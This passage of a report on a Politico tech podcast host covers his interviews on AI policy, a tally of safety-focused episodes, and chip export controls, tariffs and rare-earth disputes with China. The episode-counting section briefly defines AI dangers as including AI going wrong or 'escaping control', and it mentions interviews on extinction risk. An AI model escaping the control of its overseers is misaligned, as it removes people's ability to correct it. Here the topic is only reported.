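In 2026 the administration intervened in the industry far more forcefully than the plan had suggested. In June, the Commerce Department cited a cybersecurity risk and invoked its powers over exports to take two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market in every country. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6, which at first went only to partners the government had vetted. Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith* that both restrictions had eased by early July. Smith, Microsoft's president,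 told Fortune that Washington had been right to act on the Fable risk but had used the wrong tool. "Without rules, businesses can't plan," he said. A government without safety legislation may still regulate, and companies may find the result harder to predict.

### Two critics outside government

Overly also interviewed people who distrusted the companies the plan was meant to help. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, came on the show on 8 May 2025. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit to build AI that benefits humanity, and the nonprofit still controlled the business that made ChatGPT. The company had planned to end that control, but announced the week of the interview that it wouldn't.

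According to Politico, Hedley explained to Overly why the reversal still left doubts about OpenAI's commitment to its mission. A nonprofit board can have legal control of a company but struggle to refuse investors who have put in billions of dollars. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the restructuring because OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. For critics like Hedley, state officials were therefore the main check on the company while Congress considered limiting the states' powers over AI.

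Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and professor who advises the Vatican on AI, appeared on the podcast on 17 July, six days before the Action Plan came out. He discussed AI ethics with Overly and argued that regulators have a duty to make difficult decisions about the technology. Pope Leo XIV had repeatedly warned that AI endangers humanity. The Vatican can't impose rules on American companies, but it speaks to more than a billion Catholics and has no AI industry to protect.

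### Did safety get less attention?

Hedley and Benanti were unusual guests for 2025. The table is a rough comparison of that year with early 2024, when the show was still daily, based on Politico's episode descriptions. It covers only new episodes and leaves out those that other journalists led, according to the descriptions.

| | 1 February to 10 April 2024 | 1 May to 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
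| Episodes | 43 | 29 |
| Mention AI | 19 | 23 |
| Mainly about AI's dangers or safeguards against them | 11 | 4 |
| The row above, plus other episodes that mention AI regulation | 12 | 10 |

"Dangers" here means AI going wrong, being misused or escaping control. It includes deepfakes but not job losses. By this measure, safety's share of the AI episodes fell from 58 to 17 per cent. Its share of all episodes fell less, from 26 to 14 per cent, because AI took up much more of the show in 2025.

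The change in schedule explains most of the drop in the number of safety episodes. Overly made about one safety episode a week in early 2024 and one every two months in the later period. If safety had kept its 2024 share of the show, seven or eight of the 29 later episodes would have covered it, instead of four. The difference is small, and a few borderline cases could change it. For example, Meredith Whittaker's interview counts as a safety episode because it covered privacy risks, but she also talked about Silicon Valley's political influence.

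The news had changed too. Early 2024 was an election season, fake videos of politicians were circulating, and two of the 11 episodes were about deepfakes or AI in campaigns. In 2025 the main AI story in Washington was the attempt to remove regulation. Including episodes about regulation narrows the gap to 63 per cent of AI episodes against 43 per cent. Four other episodes in 2025 covered economic harms: lost jobs, authors' copyright, performers' rights over their work and data, and household energy bills.

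In early 2024, guests included the head of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who discussed deepfakes, and Gary Gensler, then Wall Street's chief regulator, who feared that AI could weaken the financial system. Later guests included more people who wanted to put AI to use, such as Mahan, Reeves and Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, who was selling AI to the government.

Overly rarely covered the most extreme risks in either period. In early 2024 he interviewed Bengio about the danger of human extinction and Michelle Donelan about testing advanced models. The closest equivalents in the 2025 period were his interviews with Benanti and Hedley. Between the two periods he interviewed Elizabeth Kelly of the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, Bengio again, so the decline in safety coverage probably didn't begin as soon as the first period ended.

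## How has Overly covered trade, chips and technology competition with China?

In his two and a half years as a trade reporter, Overly wrote about subjects including steel, semiconductors and food prices. His own biography mentions the Biden administration's break with "decades-old trade norms". For decades, American presidents of both parties had generally tried to lower tariffs (taxes on imports), but Trump raised them in his first term and Biden kept many of them.

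### The steel dispute with Europe

Biden inherited a dispute with the European Union over steel and aluminium. In 2018 Trump announced tariffs on both metals from almost every country, using a rarely used law that lets the government restrict trade to protect national security. The EU didn't think its steel was a security threat, and it retaliated with tariffs on American whiskey, orange juice and motorcycles.

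These were due to double on 1 December 2021. Overly and Thomas (2021) explained in *Steel And Aluminum Tariff Talks*, an October article for Politico's subscribers, that negotiators had only until the start of November because the EU needed about a month to stop the increase. Biden wanted better relations with Europe, and American companies that buy steel wanted lower prices. Steelmakers and their unions wanted to keep the protection, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the US tariffs couldn't be removed entirely.

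China made the problem harder because it produced more than half of the world's steel and, analysts agreed, sold its surplus abroad so cheaply that it distorted prices everywhere. Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, said a deal with Europe had to address this.

The U.S. and the EU announced a deal on 30 October that set a quota for European metal based on past imports. On a press call that day, Overly asked whether the deal contained specific commitments on China's excess steel or only an agreement to address it later. An official replied that the two sides had agreed to negotiate a global arrangement and wanted to "take our time", according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on a U.S.-EU Agreement* (2021).

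The question was useful because the answer distinguished what the administration had won from what it still hoped to win. The deal included one immediate safeguard, a rule about where steel was melted and poured, which officials hoped would keep Chinese steel from entering the United States through Europe.

Politico also had a podcast about trade and China, *Global Translations*, from June 2019 to January 2021, but there is no good evidence that Overly worked on it. Politico's *Global Insider*, the later name of the same feed, lists Luiza Savage and Ryan Heath as hosts of the second season, which covered supply chains, critical minerals and jobs. Most of the 2019 episodes, on subjects including Trump's tariffs and the Chinese company Huawei, list no host. One of these episodes was about China's plans for AI, and Scola and Savage (2019) wrote Politico's article on that subject. The show ended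 around the time Overly became a trade reporter.

### How chip controls are supposed to work

When Overly started hosting in 2023, much of Washington's argument with China was about computer chips. Developers train AI models by running huge numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips at once, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China chips above a certain performance level. The export controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, to make it harder for China to produce its own.

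A Chinese company can still train a model on weaker chips, but it needs more chips, electricity and time. It will also struggle to serve the finished model to as many users. The controls are therefore a way to slow China down, and even their supporters don't expect them to stop its AI industry.

American officials worried about Chinese chips well before ChatGPT. In 2016 Penny Pritzker, then commerce secretary, accused a Chinese state investment fund of trying to appropriate the global supply chain, according to The China Project's *U.S. policy on China tech and chips*. Officials grew more concerned as they realised how much AI and military equipment depended on semiconductors.

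One of critics' two main doubts is that buyers will get around the rules. Max Bergmann of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explained on Politico Tech on 1 March 2024 how Russia did this after it invaded Ukraine, obtaining restricted chips and other technology with its neighbours' help. (Politico doesn't say who interviewed him.) Advanced AI chips should be easier to track than the ordinary ones in a missile because fewer companies make them, but they are small and very expensive, which makes them worth smuggling.

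The other doubt is that the controls could backfire even if they work as intended. If a Chinese company can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which then has more money to improve its products. Nvidia loses income it could have spent on research. In The China Project's *Semiconductors and the unspoken U.S. tech policy on China, with Paul Triolo*, Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, discussed the unintended consequences of American policy, including the possibility that it would undermine national security.

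The value of the export controls depends largely on how quickly China can match American chips. If that takes ten years, the United States gains a long lead during what may be the most important period of AI development, but if it takes three, the country has given up a large market for a short delay.

Politico Tech covered the chip competition with China most directly in March 2024, when Phelim Kine interviewed Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. Overly's own interviews about the competition more often covered apps, personal data, subsidies, tariffs and minerals.

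### Chinese apps and American data

Senator Mark Warner told Overly in 2023 that he was less anxious about China dominating AI than he had been a year earlier, but still worried that Beijing would use AI to strengthen its military and intelligence services. Much of his discussion of China in Politico's article concerned Congress.

Warner and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced the RESTRICT Act, which would have given the Commerce Department more oversight of foreign-owned technology companies. The main target was TikTok, the video app with a Chinese parent company. Warner said the bill had been "lining up senators two by two, like Noah's Ark" before political attacks stalled it. He thought this was a bad sign for AI legislation, because if the parties couldn't agree on a threat from China, they were unlikely to agree on a comprehensive law for a technology that many lawmakers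 wanted to promote.

The following March, the House voted overwhelmingly to force a sale of TikTok. Overly discussed the remaining hurdles the next day with Nazak Nikakhtar, a national security lawyer who had worked at the Commerce Department. A bill about one unpopular app was probably easier to vote for than one that expanded the department's powers generally, which fits Warner's argument for smaller bills.

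The White House was worried that China could get data about Americans without owning an app. In the last week of February 2024, it took two actions to limit China's access, including an executive order against selling large sets of sensitive personal data to China and other rival countries. Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, returned to the podcast on 4 March to explain why the actions were necessary and how they fitted into the president's AI agenda, according to Politico.

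AI makes such data more valuable to a spy agency. People can't read through the location records of millions of phones, but software can search them for someone who works at a military base and goes to a casino every night. An analyst could then check whether that person has debts.

Five days before the Buchanan episode, Overly interviewed the journalist Byron Tau about his book *Means of Control*, on the contractors who sell Americans' personal information to federal agencies. The White House was trying to close part of this market while its own agencies bought from it. A strong privacy law could have restricted both kinds of buyer, but Congress hadn't passed one. When two committee chairs backed a new privacy bill that April, Overly and his colleague Alfred Ng spent an episode on the disagreements that could stall it.

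### Becoming more like China

By then the United States was also copying some of China's methods, with subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act that resembled Beijing's support for its own chipmakers. In March 2024 the administration announced support for Intel that could be worth up to $44.5 billion, including tax credits.

On 5 April Overly discussed this change with Michael Froman, who ran the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Froman had been Barack Obama's trade representative, a job that involved negotiating agreements to open markets. According to Politico, the two talked about Biden's protectionist policies and why becoming "more like China" might be necessary.

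The case for subsidies is that a country can't rely on a rival, or on factories within easy reach of a rival's military, for parts that its weapons and computers need. Private companies won't fix this alone if it's cheaper to manufacture in Asia. But officials then have to choose which companies to pay, and the companies have every reason to lobby them. A March episode with Brendan Bordelon covered how Intel had lobbied for its money.

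In 2022 Biden promised that the law would help Hemlock Semiconductor, a Michigan supplier to the chip industry. In an episode on 21 February 2024, Overly and the reporter Christine Mui looked at what happened next. Hemlock hadn't received the support it expected, and other suppliers complained that too little money was going to companies like them. If they were right, the United States could end up with new chip factories that still depended on foreign materials.

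### Tariffs and rare earths

Five episodes of Politico Tech between 7 March and 14 April 2025 dealt at least partly with tariffs, which Trump preferred to subsidies. One was about California, whose budget depends heavily on taxes from the technology industry. In another, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said his country was "not like some small country that you can push around".

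Froman returned on 3 April, just after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Other governments wanted exemptions, and Politico noted that technology issues, including the sale of TikTok and foreign taxes on digital services, had become part of the bargaining. A risk of using tariffs for many purposes at once is that a president who raises them for security reasons may lower them in exchange for something unrelated to security.

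A week later Trump withdrew most of the new tariffs but raised those on China to 125 per cent. At that rate, an American company that imports $100 of Chinese parts owes the government another $125, and it has to absorb the cost, charge its customers more or find another supplier. Nikakhtar returned as Overly's guest on 10 April and argued that the economic pain was necessary. They also discussed how Beijing could retaliate against the technology industry.

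Nikakhtar's position went further than the one Froman had discussed the year before. Both involved paying more to depend less on China, but subsidies spread the cost among taxpayers and give companies time to build factories, while a sudden tariff raises costs for whoever needs the goods now. Her argument is strongest if the pain is temporary and new suppliers appear. For some products, new suppliers will take years to appear, and a company deciding whether to build a factory also has to guess whether the tariff will last.

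In October, China showed how it could retaliate when it threatened to restrict trade in rare earths, metals used in microchips, smartphones and the magnets in electric cars. China dominates the processing of these metals, so it could do to American manufacturers roughly what the United States was doing to Chinese AI companies. On 16 October, Overly discussed the threat with Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, who explained why the next few weeks would be pivotal.

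Two weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, reached a truce, and Beijing suspended the new restrictions for a year. The United States still depended on Chinese supplies. In March, Overly had talked with the reporter Hannah Northey about one possible alternative, Greenland's minerals, but opening a mine takes far longer than a year.

The dispute complicates the case for both tariffs and chip controls. Someone who agrees with Nikakhtar could say that China's threat proves the United States should have reduced its dependence sooner. A critic could answer that American pressure provoked the threat before the United States was ready for it. Both may be right, in which case the United States should find other suppliers before it applies pressure.

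### Selling American AI abroad

The competition involves both restrictions on technology and other countries' choices about whose AI to use. According to Politico, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security told Overly that China was ahead in exporting AI, even though many people thought the United States was better at developing it.

In May 2025 a group of technology executives followed Trump to Saudi Arabia and announced billions of dollars in AI investments and partnerships. In a 15 May podcast episode with "compute, not crude" in its title, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Overly that the new arrangement would benefit both the companies and the Gulf states, and that the United States needed it to stay ahead of China.

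The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and data centres need a lot of both. A country that builds its AI industry on American chips is less likely to buy Chinese ones. But the more chips leave the United States, the harder it is to know who uses them. A Chinese company doesn't have to smuggle chips out of a Gulf data centre if it can rent time on them over the internet, so a chip deal with a Gulf state needs checks on customers as well as shipments.

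Soliman was defending sales to partners. That summer Trump decided to let China itself buy some American chips. Dean Ball discussed the decision with Overly in his August interview, but Politico doesn't indicate which side he took.

The chip at issue was Nvidia's H20, a weaker model designed for the Chinese market. Supporters of selling such chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers using American technology and deny Chinese chipmakers some of their best customers. Opponents reply that China is short of computing power, so each chip helps it train or run more AI. The two sides disagree partly about how many good chips China can make itself. Refusing to sell mostly hurts Nvidia if China can make plenty, but otherwise the sales remove the shortage that the controls were meant to create.

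Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider licences for such chips case by case, rather than presume it would refuse them. The department can change these rules without Congress, and may have done so again since.
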